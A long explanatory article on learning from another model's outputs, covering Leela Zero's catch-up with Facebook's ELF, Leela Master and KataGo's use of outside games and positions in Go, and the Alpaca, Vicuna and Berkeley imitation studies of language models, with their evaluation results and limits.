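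Wu found that the last several Leela Zero networks he tested, up to #225, were much stronger than ELF v2 when each used 1,600 simulations, though this condition again favored the slower 40-block networks. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) also ranks the latest versions of Leela Zero above ELF.

### Why the project's own graph rose too fast

Leela Zero's website showed a much steeper rise in rating. It set random play at zero and added up the Elo differences from successive promotion matches. By the end of July 2018 the total was almost 12,000, and chut asked how to compare this with AlphaGo Master's rating of under 5,000.

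The site also rated ELF. It took the rating of ELF's latest Leela Zero opponent and added the lead implied by their match. ELF v0's rating rose from 11,198 on May 4 to 12,080 on July 30, although its weights had not changed. Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 over the same period. Uberdude subtracted ELF's false gain of 882 and got 232 points of real progress for Leela Zero, about a fifth of the rise shown on the graph.

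Vargo checked the graph in another way. In *LZ's progression* (2018) he listed the 11 promotion matches between April 22 and May 14. If each win rate were exact and carried over to other opponents, one could multiply the odds. The first new network won 243 games and lost 194, the second won 235 and lost 198, so the second should beat the original network at odds of

(243/194) × (235/198) = 1.49

or about 60% of the time. After all 11 matches, the calculation gives 93%. In a direct match of 100 games, the newest network beat the oldest by 78 to 22. That is a real gain of about 220 Elo, where the chain predicted 456.

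Luck accounts for part of the difference. Jlt calculated that if two networks are equally strong, the new one has about one chance in 39 of winning 55% of 400 games. A new network that does so goes onto the graph some 36 points above the old one. The project tested many candidates and recorded only those that passed, so lucky results accumulated. Another user, moha, pointed out that even if a bug made every network play at random, one would win a promotion match now and then, and the graph would keep rising.

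Leela Zero also promoted networks for beating their predecessors, whose habits and weaknesses they largely shared. Such a gain may be smaller against a different engine. Bill Spight, another forum user, suspected that ELF was exploiting weaknesses shared by successive Leela Zero networks, and suggested training against ELF for a while.

### The change in openings

If Leela Zero was learning from ELF, its openings might show it. 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* counted the corner patterns each network played in its matches.

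In early May 2018, the patterns Leela Zero played most often included the early 3-3 invasion, which AlphaGo had made popular. Network 521b0868, promoted on May 20, approached stones on the 4-4 point from outside much more often than before, but it still played the invasion about three times for every two outside approaches. Half a day later, 11057dd7 replaced it. In the new network, an outside approach was the most common pattern and the invasion ranked tenth. The invasion ranked twelfth in 7c6588ce, the best network of May 21.

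The style changed suddenly with 11057dd7, and far more than the strength did, since the network won promotion by an ordinary 231 games to 180. The dates are compatible with imitation, because ELF games would have needed some time to fill part of the window and new networks would have needed time to learn from them. 361points left open whether ELF was the cause or the timing was a coincidence.

Simple copying is less likely because ELF itself still favoured the 3-3 invasion in some common openings, as Uberdude found when he examined ELF v1 that August. The version available in May was v0, which may have favoured different moves. Leela Zero's evaluations also still differed from ELF's. On an empty board, #157 gave Black a 46.5% chance of winning, against 49.2% from ELF v0 and 52% from v1. It also rated a quiet reply to a corner approach as perfectly good, while ELF v1 rated the same reply as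 a mistake that lowered the player's chance of winning by 7 percentage points.

A shared error would be stronger evidence of copying than a shared opening. ELF was poor at ladders, long forced chases across the board in which one misjudged stone decides the outcome. Leela Zero also misread ladders, but it had done so before ELF's release, so even this shared weakness isn't evidence of copying.

### Other reasons for the improvement

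The project changed its self-play settings at about the same time. The forum user jokkebk mentioned a new setting, "t=1", that arrived with ELF, but did not know what it meant. It probably referred to the temperature of move selection. At a temperature of 1, the engine picks each move at random in proportion to how often the search tried it, instead of always playing the most-tried move. That would give the network a wider range of positions to learn from, and could have changed its style without any games from ELF. The new setting is a weaker explanation for the openings if Leela Zero already selected its first 30 moves this way, as AlphaGo Zero did.

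Promotions did speed up. Vargo's chain implies a gain of 175 points in the two weeks to May 2 and 281 in the next 12 days. But Leela Zero made no visible progress against ELF in the early part of this rise. ELF won 93.3% of the games in their first match and 94% in their second, although Leela Zero's rating had risen by 229 points between the two. The networks may have been adapting to the new settings or winning promotion by luck. They may also have been learning from ELF in ways that did not yet help them beat it.

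Leela Zero was also still learning from its own games. It had about 7 million by May 2018, and the dataset in *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* runs to game 21 million. ELF had become strong by learning from its own games, so Leela Zero could in principle have caught up the same way, given enough games and a large enough network. ELF's games may have helped it catch up sooner, as Wu thought, but the final result doesn't show that Leela Zero needed them.

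The main possible causes of Leela Zero's improvement from May to July 2018 are ELF's games, the changed settings and continued self-play. The match scores don't show how much each contributed. Later, the 40-block networks clearly mattered too, at least when both engines had the same number of simulations.

### A test with and without ELF's games

The project could have separated these causes by training two copies of its best network from early May 2018, with the same size, temperature, promotion rule and number of training steps. One copy would have added games played by ELF to its training window, and the other an equal number of its own games. If the first copy had ended up 100 Elo stronger, ELF's games would have accounted for 100 points, or 22%, of the 457-point gap.

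A thousand games by each copy against ELF v0 would have measured their difference in strength to within about 35 points. But Tian and colleagues saw strength swing widely between successive networks in a single training run, so a fair comparison would have used several networks from each copy. It would also have needed an opponent from outside the experiment, because a network trained on ELF's games might learn to beat ELF without getting much stronger in general.

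A third copy could have trained on only the moves and results of the same ELF games, without the search probabilities. This would have tested imitation of outputs alone and shown how much of any benefit depended on having ELF's weights.

Since the server labeled every game with the network that played it, someone could still remove the ELF games from the archive and train again. This would be only a partial test, because Leela Zero's later games came from networks that ELF may already have influenced. Some of the training data was also unavailable by 2019 because of hosting problems, according to Wu.

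## Leela Master and KataGo and their use of outside games

While Leela Zero's volunteers were chasing ELF in 2018, a developer who goes by the name pangafu used their games to train a separate family of networks, Leela Master. These run inside Leela Zero's search program. As pangafu (2018), in *Leela Master Weight*, explains, the training data mixed records of Leela Zero's self-play with games from a public collection. This is close to pure output imitation. (The same page also links to Leela Zero's full training files, which include the search probabilities, so some networks may have had more to learn from.)

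David Wu's engine, KataGo, also made some use of other players' games, but it never trained on their moves or results.

### Leela Master's mixtures

The GX networks, which have 15 blocks, are numbered by their training mixture. GX10 to GX19 trained on 10% "human style" games, GX20 to GX29 on 20%, and so on up to 100%. Pangafu kept raising the share to find the point at which strength would fall, but by his account it never did. He reported that the style changed often from one network to the next, while the strength was "almost same". He also reported that two other series, W and E, matched Leela Zero networks of the same size after training on 70% human-style games.

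This is surprising, because Leela Zero was much stronger than the people in the collection. One likely explanation is that each GX network continued from the weights of an earlier one. Pangafu describes changing the training games over time, and he mentions a fresh start only for a later series, OZ. If the GX networks did build on earlier ones, those in the 100% group had already learned from Leela Zero's games before they trained on human-style games alone. Their strength would then show that human games did little damage to a strong network, but it wouldn't show that human games could have produced one.

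Pangafu thought Leela Zero's games were better for teaching openings and human games were better for teaching endings, so for OZ he used more of each where it seemed to help.

### Independent ratings

In *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*, xela (2018), an Australian amateur, tested several of these networks on a home computer. Xela gave both sides equal time, so larger networks ran fewer simulations. The five-minute ratings below come from xela's September 2019 update, and the 20-minute ratings from December 2018. Most have a margin of error of around 100 points or a little more.

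| Network | Blocks | Training games | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF | 20 | Its own | 4,506 | 4,481 |
| Leela Master GX47 | 15 | 40% human-style | 4,499 | 4,394 |
| Leela Zero #157 | 15 | Mainly its own | 4,390 | 4,378 |
| Leela Master Z2 | 30 | Leela Zero's | 3,912 | 3,801 |
| Leela Master B5 | 30 | Leela Zero's and human-style | 3,905 | 3,433 |
| Leela Master W11 | 20 | 70% human-style | 3,802 | 3,118 |
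| Leela Master E8 | 10 | 70% human-style | 3,787 | |
| "Zediir" network | | Human games from the Tygem server | 3,367 | 2,870 |

GX47 and Leela Zero's #157 both have 15 blocks and are equally strong within the margin of error. This supports the idea that a student can match a teacher of its own size by training on the teacher's games, even when 40% of the training games come from elsewhere. But #157 dates from July 2018. By the time xela tested GX47 that September, Leela Zero had larger networks, and GX47 may have learned from their games too.

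The evidence for W and E is weaker, because pangafu doesn't name the Leela Zero networks he compared them with. In five-minute games, W11 and E8 came close to Leela Zero's #116 (3,844), which predates ELF's release.

Z2's low rating is harder to explain if the teacher's games were what mattered. Pangafu trained the Z series on a random sample from Leela Zero's latest 3 million games, with no human games, and Z2 still rated nearly 600 points below GX47. Its size made it slower, and its number suggests that it came early in its series. Whatever the reason, the rating gap between these two networks trained on the same teacher's games was larger than the gap between Leela Zero and ELF in May 2018.

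The Zediir network gives some idea of how strong a network can get from human games alone. Another Leela Zero user had trained it on the Tygem games, and it rated about 1,130 points below GX47 in the five-minute games and 1,520 below in the longer ones. Using it as a stand-in for GX47 before imitation would overstate the effect of imitation, because the two networks came from different people and pangafu doesn't say whether the first GX networks started from Leela Zero's weights. By that comparison, GX47 closed the whole gap to #157.

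Nobody appears to have published a match across the whole GX series, but users tested two of the later networks. In *Leela Master GX88 plays good 4h games against Leela 0.11*, a forum thread that splee99 started in early 2019, the user Vargo played both against an older engine that received extra stones at the start. With a three-stone handicap, GX88 (80% human-style) won 10–0 and GXAA (100%) won 9–1. With four stones, they lost 2–8 and 1–9. The two networks' scores are close, as one would expect from pangafu's account, but 20 games each are too few to rule out a difference of a hundred rating points or more.

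In the same thread, Sorin, of the website 361points, noticed that GXAA played more like Leela Zero than GX88 did and chose the early 3-3 invasion much more often. This would be odd for a network trained only on human-style games, unless it had kept the style from earlier training or learned it from recent human games. Splee99 found GX88 slightly weaker than the Leela Zero networks of that winter.

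### AlphaGo's games in the collection

The "human style" games included some played by engines. Pangafu took them mainly from a collection that yenw (2017) shared online in *Welcome to Download the computer-go-dataset*, using both its human games and its folder of engine games. In June 2017 that folder held 5,449 games, most of them by engines playing on public servers.

| Engine | Games |
|---|---|
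| DeepZenGo and an earlier version of Zen | 2,522 |
| Fine Art, under several account names | 1,445 |
| An account called Leela(P) | 1,354 |
| AlphaGo | 128 |

(Some forum users doubted that Leela(P) was a program. Yenw replied that no person could play all day without rest.)

The collection's 128 AlphaGo games were all that were public at the time. Leela Master therefore very probably trained on some of them, which the record doesn't show for any of the other engines that followed AlphaGo in 2016 to 2018. But the collection had 1,645,958 games. If pangafu sampled it evenly, about one human-style game in 12,900 was AlphaGo's, far too few to affect the ratings. He could have given the engine folder more weight, but he didn't publish how much he used from each folder.

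### KataGo's main result

KataGo learned from its own games, starting from random play. In a run in May and June 2019, Wu trained it without existing games for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs). Its final network was slightly stronger than ELF v2 running inside Leela Zero's search. Wu estimated that the run took 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of what ELF's training had taken.

KataGo's gains came from better training methods. In one, the network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so a finished game supplies 361 answers to learn from instead of a single win or loss. This eases the shortage of results described earlier. Another, global pooling, lets the network combine information from the whole board.

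Human games did help Wu find these methods. According to KataGo's history of its training runs, both came out of earlier experiments in which he trained networks on professional games. He used those games to test network designs and never trained KataGo itself on them.

So a follower with about 28 GPUs could pass Facebook's engine within three weeks without copying it, even though ELF's games were already public.

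### Small networks trained on large networks' games

KataGo's next run, from December 2019 to June 2020, provides ratings for the same network before and after it trained on a stronger network's games, a comparison missing from the Leela Master ratings. During the run, Wu moved self-play to larger networks but kept training some of the smaller ones on the larger ones' games. KataGo's history gives ratings for all of them from a single pool, with 1,200 simulations per move.

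| Student | Rating before | Rating after | Strongest teacher by then | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 blocks | 512 | 935 | 1,293 (20 blocks) | 54% |
| 20 blocks | 1,293 | 1,529 | 1,687 (40 blocks) | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the ratings. It measures a student that already played well and then trained on games from networks with more blocks. A smaller network may be unable to represent everything a larger one has learned, so there is no reason to expect 100%.

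These percentages are probably higher than an outside developer with only game records could expect. Wu's small networks trained on KataGo's full training data, not just moves and results. They also trained for longer, which may account for some of the gain.

### Outside games as starting positions

By the spring of 2020 KataGo was superhuman but still had blind spots. One was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner sequence that can follow the early 3-3 invasion and is named after a Chinese professional. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu, who posts as lightvector (2021), thought it might be more complex than the most notorious older sequences and said some of its lines are blind spots even for engines "if trained without aid". The March 2020 notes on KataGo's releases page, *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, include an option that makes the engine avoid the sequence.

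More self-play may not cure a blind spot of this kind, because the network trains on search results in which the move hardly appears, and so keeps giving it a low probability. A hypothetical example using the search formula given earlier shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the search values its preferred move at Q = 0.50 and an odd-looking move at 0.45 until it looks further ahead, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. With c = 1, the search first tries the odd move after about 4,100 simulations, so a training search of only 1,000 simulations never tries it. If the odd move's probability were 0.1, a 1,000-simulation search would try it about 40 times, which might be enough to discover that it works.

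In the last 40 days of the 2020 run, Wu used outside games to break this circle. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* gives the share of outside data as 5% to 10%, varying over time. For the flying dagger, the method worked like this:

1. Wu supplied a position from partway through the sequence, taken from an outside game or built by hand.
2. KataGo began a self-play game from that position instead of from an empty board.
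3. Some positions also carried a "hint", a possible good move that the network did not expect. The software made sure that the search looked at this move more deeply.
4. The search ran, and the share of simulations it gave to each move became the policy network's training target.
5. KataGo played both sides to the end, and the result became the target for judging the position.

If the hinted move was bad, the search would favor other moves and the network would learn to avoid it. A network that trained directly on the outside game, as Leela Master did, would learn to copy the move whether it was good or bad. It would also learn to judge the position by who won that game, even if the winner was losing at that point and the opponent blundered 100 moves later.

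This reverses the roles in DAgger, since outside players supply the positions and KataGo works out the answers. An outside player doesn't need to be stronger than KataGo, as long as it reached a position that KataGo would not have reached alone.

Wu had tried a purer version in 2019 on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go. In a post for Jane Street, a trading firm that supported KataGo, he described a week of training in which about 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem. Most of those positions came from people's attempted solutions and from lines that KataGo preferred. KataGo received neither the move that people thought best nor their evaluation of the position.

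KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, including one of the strangest only in the last few days of training. It also suggested three new ones. Black won by 3 points in the best human line, while White won by 1 or 2 in KataGo's. Analysts had not fully checked the new line when Wu wrote, but the network had clearly gone beyond the human solutions that supplied its starting positions. Those solutions still helped it considerably by directing it to lines that people had found worth studying.

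### The effect on KataGo's strength

Outside positions, which Wu began using after day 117, did not clearly make KataGo stronger overall. The ratings below are from KataGo's history of the run.

| Day of training | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,643 | 1,687 |
| 129 | 1,561 | 1,651 | 1,698 |
| 136.5 | 1,547 | 1,653 | 1,680 |
| 145.5 | 1,539 | 1,648 | 1,690 |
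| 157 | 1,645 | 1,908 | 1,919 |

Between days 117 and 145.5 the three networks gained 10, 5 and 3 points. The jump at the end followed cuts to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. Wu was sure that these cuts, not the outside positions, caused the large gains.

He didn't run a parallel copy without the outside positions, so it isn't clear whether those positions held the ratings back. The 40-block network had gained 74 points in the three weeks before day 117 and then stopped improving, perhaps because it had reached its limit at the old learning rate. Another possibility, given in KataGo's release note, is that the networks had to "spend effort" on shapes that rarely arise in games against themselves.

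The rating pool was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit, because it contained only KataGo's own networks, which rarely play into the positions they evaluate poorly. But an opponent who knows the flying dagger can choose to play it.

Some evidence suggests that KataGo's hand-built flying dagger positions helped with the flying dagger itself. Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues look for ways to beat strong Go engines and publish their games on a website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. They trained one of their test networks without those positions, and it seemed to have the old weakness when the professional Ryan Li played the sequence against it. Their network also had a different design from KataGo's, so the missing positions may not fully explain the weakness.

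KataGo did not need outside games to pass its rivals. Wu's rough guess was that #272, one of Leela Zero's late networks, would rate between 1,250 and 1,450 on this scale. KataGo's 40-block network had reached 1,687 before it trained on any outside positions.

### The current public run

Since November 2020, volunteers have continued KataGo's training in a public run called kata1, which had produced 93 million training games by April 2026. The run still uses outside positions. In later documentation, KataGo's developers write that outside data isn't necessary to reach the top level, but that it helps mildly against some opponents and noticeably for people who use the engine to analyze games.

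Some of the positions now come from attacks on KataGo. Wang and colleagues had trained an opponent that beats it by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Since December 2022, about 0.1% of the self-play games have started from positions in which this attack is under way, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. After several months, this training had largely fixed the weakness, and a KataGo network playing without search beat the original attacker in 94% of 2,000 games. But when the researchers trained the attacker further, it used a close variant of the attack to win 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move.

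Other developers train on KataGo's data. In March 2026 a contributor called hzy released a network trained mostly on the public run's data with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Like Wu's small networks, it had the full training data. By April it was the strongest confidently rated network on KataGo's website, ahead of the official networks whose games it had trained on. The project has since begun to generate self-play games with a larger network from hzy and the company ZhiziGo.

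### A parallel in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learns by self-play, has a similar arrangement. *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) describes two kinds of network: "T" networks, which learn from their own games, and "J" networks, which train on the T networks' games. The J networks are stronger, and the developers use them in tournaments. Stockfish, a rival engine with a much faster search, has also trained its evaluation network, the counterpart of a value network, on Leela Chess Zero's data. Stockfish has generally been the stronger of the two in recent tournaments, but it was already one of the best engines before it used that data, so its lead doesn't show how much it learned from Leela.

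## Alpaca and Vicuna, the fine-tunes of March 2023

Imitating language models by training on their outputs became widely known in March 2023, when two university teams each turned a base model into a chatbot for a few hundred dollars. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released Alpaca on March 13. LMSYS, a team from the University of California, Berkeley, and four other institutions, released Vicuna on March 30. Both teams fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had just made available to researchers, on text from OpenAI's models.

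These cases are easier to measure than the ones in Go because researchers could give the same tests to LLaMA, its fine-tuned versions and OpenAI's models. Depending on the test, Vicuna closed anywhere from none to about three-quarters of the gap between LLaMA and OpenAI's models.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

In *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), the student was LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The teacher was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and that customers could pay to query.

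The team needed many varied questions for the teacher, so it adapted the method in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The method starts with a pool of 175 human-written tasks, each with an answer. A program gives a language model eight tasks from the pool and prompts it to write more. The program throws out new tasks that are too similar to old ones, adds the rest to the pool and repeats the process. The model also writes the answers to the new tasks.

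In the original version, GPT-3 wrote the tasks and answers and was then trained on them, so the teacher and the student were the same model. The Stanford team generated the examples with text-davinci-003 instead, and saved money by requesting 20 instructions at a time. They got 52,000 examples for less than $500, or about a cent each.

Stanford's code repository gives the format. Every example has an instruction and an output, and about 40% also have an input for the instruction to work on. An invented example would look like this:

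| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Rewrite the sentence in the past tense. |
| Input | The committee meets in the town hall. |
| Output | The committee met in the town hall. |

The training software put the instruction and input into a fixed template, and LLaMA learned to continue it with the output, using the hard loss described earlier.

Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), Meta had used 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the same model, about 3,400 times as many as the fine-tuning took.

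### The 90–89 comparison

Five students on the Stanford team then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which was which. They used the 252 test instructions from *Self-Instruct*, which cover practical tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

With only 179 decided comparisons, this result is consistent with a true win rate between about 43% and 58%. The tasks were also fairly easy. LMSYS pointed out that the best chatbots answered them so well that people had trouble telling the answers apart, and a tie on easy tasks doesn't rule out a big difference on hard ones.

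Several of the same researchers ran a larger test that May. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers to compare answers to 805 instructions. Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 40.7% of the time, and LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning beat it 6.5% of the time. Since an equal would win 50%, the gap recovered is

(40.7 − 6.5) / (50 − 6.5) = 79%

A version trained on only 10,000 of the examples won 44.3%, so the other 42,000 made no visible difference.

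Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one of their examples, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though Dodoma replaced it in 1974. They also showed that Alpaca could write convincing misinformation.

### Vicuna and the 90% figure

Vicuna's training data came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS collected about 70,000 of them and removed some that were inappropriate or of low quality. The resulting dataset was about 40 times as large as Alpaca's and had real users' questions, longer answers and follow-up questions. It cost nothing to generate, because users had already had the conversations. Fine-tuning LLaMA 13B took a day on eight GPUs and cost only about $300, because LMSYS used cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time.

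LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, the team had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, help write 80 questions in eight categories. For each question, GPT-4 then read the answers of two chatbots side by side and gave each a score of up to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS added up the scores and divided Vicuna's total by ChatGPT's:

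638 / 693 = 92%

Vicuna also met three other opponents.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 513 | 694 | 6.4 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 | 7.3 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 8.7 |

The percentage sounds more impressive than it is, because GPT-4 rarely gave low scores. LLaMA averaged 6.4 without any fine-tuning, which by the same arithmetic gave it 74% of ChatGPT's quality (513/693). Vicuna's 638 closed about 69% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. That estimate is also rough, because LLaMA and ChatGPT were never compared directly and Vicuna's total varied by up to 66 points depending on the opponent.

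The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's judgments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 compare answers to the same 80 questions in both orders. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first, but on only 23.8% when it came second. Vicuna's win rate against Alpaca was 92.5% in either order.

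LMSYS had marked the 90% claim with an asterisk and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team also wrote that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics, might get facts wrong and might misidentify itself. Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) still objected in *INSTRUCTEVAL* that the claim could mislead people into thinking that highly capable models are easy to reproduce.

### What the first tests could miss

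Both teams tested their models mostly on short, self-contained requests. These tests could show whether a model understood a request, stayed on topic and wrote a well-organized answer, but they were much worse at showing whether it knew difficult facts or could solve hard problems.

Only one of Vicuna's eight question categories, with ten questions, covered code and mathematics. If a chatbot matched ChatGPT at 8.5 points on each of the other 70 questions but averaged 3 points to ChatGPT's 9 on these ten, the totals would be 625 and 685. The chatbot would be rated at 91% of ChatGPT's quality despite being nearly useless at code and mathematics.

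Judges can also mistake a fluent answer for a correct one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the Vicuna team's follow-up paper, includes a case of this. Asked how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated itself, while Vicuna gave three tidy examples. The first was that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up, but bond purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4 still called the answer relevant and accurate.

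The paper measured this weakness on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it first worked out its own answer and could refer to it.

Human judges have similar problems. Zheng and colleagues found that when GPT-4 and a human expert both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* tended to prefer longer answers.

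### Later benchmark scores

By June 2023 there were several better tests of Vicuna. LMSYS runs Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) turned 42,000 of these votes into Elo ratings. Zheng and colleagues created MT-bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 new questions, each with a follow-up. Chia and colleagues used tests with known answers.

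| Test | LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B | ChatGPT | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (Elo from users' votes) | 826 | 1,061 | 1,130 | 77% |
| MT-bench (GPT-4's score out of 10) | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 71% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects (Zheng and colleagues) | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 22% |
| MMLU (Chia and colleagues) | 46.2 | 49.7 | 70.0 | 15% |
| CRASS, reasoning about cause and effect | 58.8 | 60.9 | 90.5 | 7% |
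| HumanEval, programming problems | 13.4 | 15.2 | 48.1 | 5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult mixed tasks | 37.1 | 37.1 | 49.5 | 0% |
| DROP, arithmetic on facts in a passage | 35.3 | 32.9 | 64.1 | −8% |

(The last column is calculated from the scores. Zheng and colleagues tested a newer Vicuna, trained on 125,000 conversations, which may explain why their MMLU figure is higher.)

Users and GPT-4 both rated Vicuna most of the way to ChatGPT, but on tests with known answers it was barely closer than LLaMA. This is partly because a base model, which only continues text, does badly in conversation however much knowledge it has, so learning to behave like an assistant greatly improves its results in a preference test. That training matters much less on MMLU, where Zheng and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, so even a base model had examples to follow.

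The difference is especially clear for programming. On MT-bench's coding questions, Vicuna won 36.9% of its comparisons with other models, against 2.1% for LLaMA and 55.0% for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Vicuna therefore closed 66% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, which runs each program to see whether it works, it closed 5%. In mathematics Vicuna did badly even on MT-bench, closing 19% of the gap, compared with 86% in the humanities.

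Vicuna also had trouble with follow-up questions, which LMSYS's first test didn't include. Its MT-bench score fell from 6.81 on the first question to 5.96 on the second. GPT-3.5's fell only from 8.08 to 7.81.

Alpaca's scores follow the same pattern at a lower level. The 13B version closed 34% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in Chatbot Arena, 36% on MT-bench and 5% on MMLU. GPT-3.5 is only a stand-in for the teacher here, because Alpaca was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003.

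### What came from LLaMA and what came from OpenAI

Most of the two chatbots' knowledge came from LLaMA's pretraining. Alpaca's training examples contain 4.4 million tokens, while Meta had trained LLaMA 7B on a trillion. The teachers mainly supplied a style of answering. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers, like those of text-davinci-003, were shorter than ChatGPT's.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments with different training sets for LLaMA 7B help to separate the two.

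| Training data | Tokens | MT-bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Alpaca's examples | 4.4 million | 4.54 | 40.1 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| First exchange of every conversation | 184 million | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| All conversations | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

The 3,000 selected conversations produced almost the entire gain on MT-bench, but less than a fifth of the gain on MMLU. So a model can pick up the style from very few examples, though these weren't a representative sample, because the team chose conversations with several answers from GPT-4. The MMLU score kept rising with more data, which suggests that LLaMA learned something besides style. It may have learned new facts, or become better at using facts it already had. Researchers at Berkeley soon ran a controlled test of what more imitation data adds.

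A model can also learn much of the assistant's manner without a stronger teacher. *Self-Instruct* trained GPT-3 on its own answers, only 58% of which were correct in a sample of 200. Before the training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which was trained on examples from people.

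The same paper contains the closest thing to a comparison of training with and without a teacher. The researchers kept the instructions, had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers, and trained GPT-3 again. In human ratings, the new model did 10% better than the one trained on GPT-3's own answers. The teacher's better answers therefore helped, but GPT-3 had already improved a lot without them.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with LLaMA. The model wrote instructions to which existing web pages would be good answers, picked the best pairs and was trained on them. On the Alpaca leaderboard, the resulting model beat every other LLaMA-based model that hadn't used a stronger model's outputs.

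### Licences and the end of the Alpaca demonstration

Neither team could offer its model commercially. Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for Alpaca: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and the team hadn't built adequate safety measures. LMSYS also limited Vicuna's demo to non-commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for generated data and ShareGPT's privacy practices. The work spread despite OpenAI's terms. Stanford published all 52,000 examples, so others could repeat the training without paying OpenAI. LMSYS released Vicuna's weights but kept the conversations private.

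Stanford had also put Alpaca online for anyone to try, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in its answers. The team later took it down because of hosting costs and the "inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose of sharing the research.

### The recipe since 2023

Dubois and colleagues soon trained the 10,000-example version of Alpaca further, using reinforcement learning on crowdworkers' preferences. Its win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 44.3% to 55.1%, so by this measure it surpassed the model it had imitated. However, its answers also more than doubled in length, and the crowdworkers liked long answers.

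LMSYS trained Vicuna 33B, released in June 2023, from a larger base model and on more conversations. It scored 7.12 on MT-bench and 59.2 on MMLU, compared with 6.39 and 52.1 for the 13B version. The larger LLaMA probably accounts for much of the MMLU gain.

Alpaca's examples are still used, but mainly for research on training methods. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), for example, uses a cleaned version as one of three datasets for comparing ways to weight the training loss. Developers who want to catch up with a leading model can now imitate reasoning traces, a richer kind of output.

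## The Berkeley experiments on imitating ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, many people in the technology industry expected open models to catch up with OpenAI's models soon, partly because Vicuna and similar chatbots had done well in their first tests. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this expectation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). They trained a series of student models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of data, its subject matter and the base model, and gave every student the same tests. More data from ordinary conversations made the students sound more like ChatGPT, but their scores in knowledge, programming and mathematics stayed flat or fell.

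### Models, data and tests

The smallest student started from GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, and the others started from LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest was about 1/6,700 the size of the trillion-token dataset on which Meta had pretrained LLaMA 13B.

The main dataset cost nothing to generate, because people had already posted ChatGPT's answers online. It combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection comparing ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges from two public chat servers. In a small sample of the ShareGPT requests, about a third were for a piece of writing, and programming and general questions each made up about a sixth, with no separate category for mathematics.

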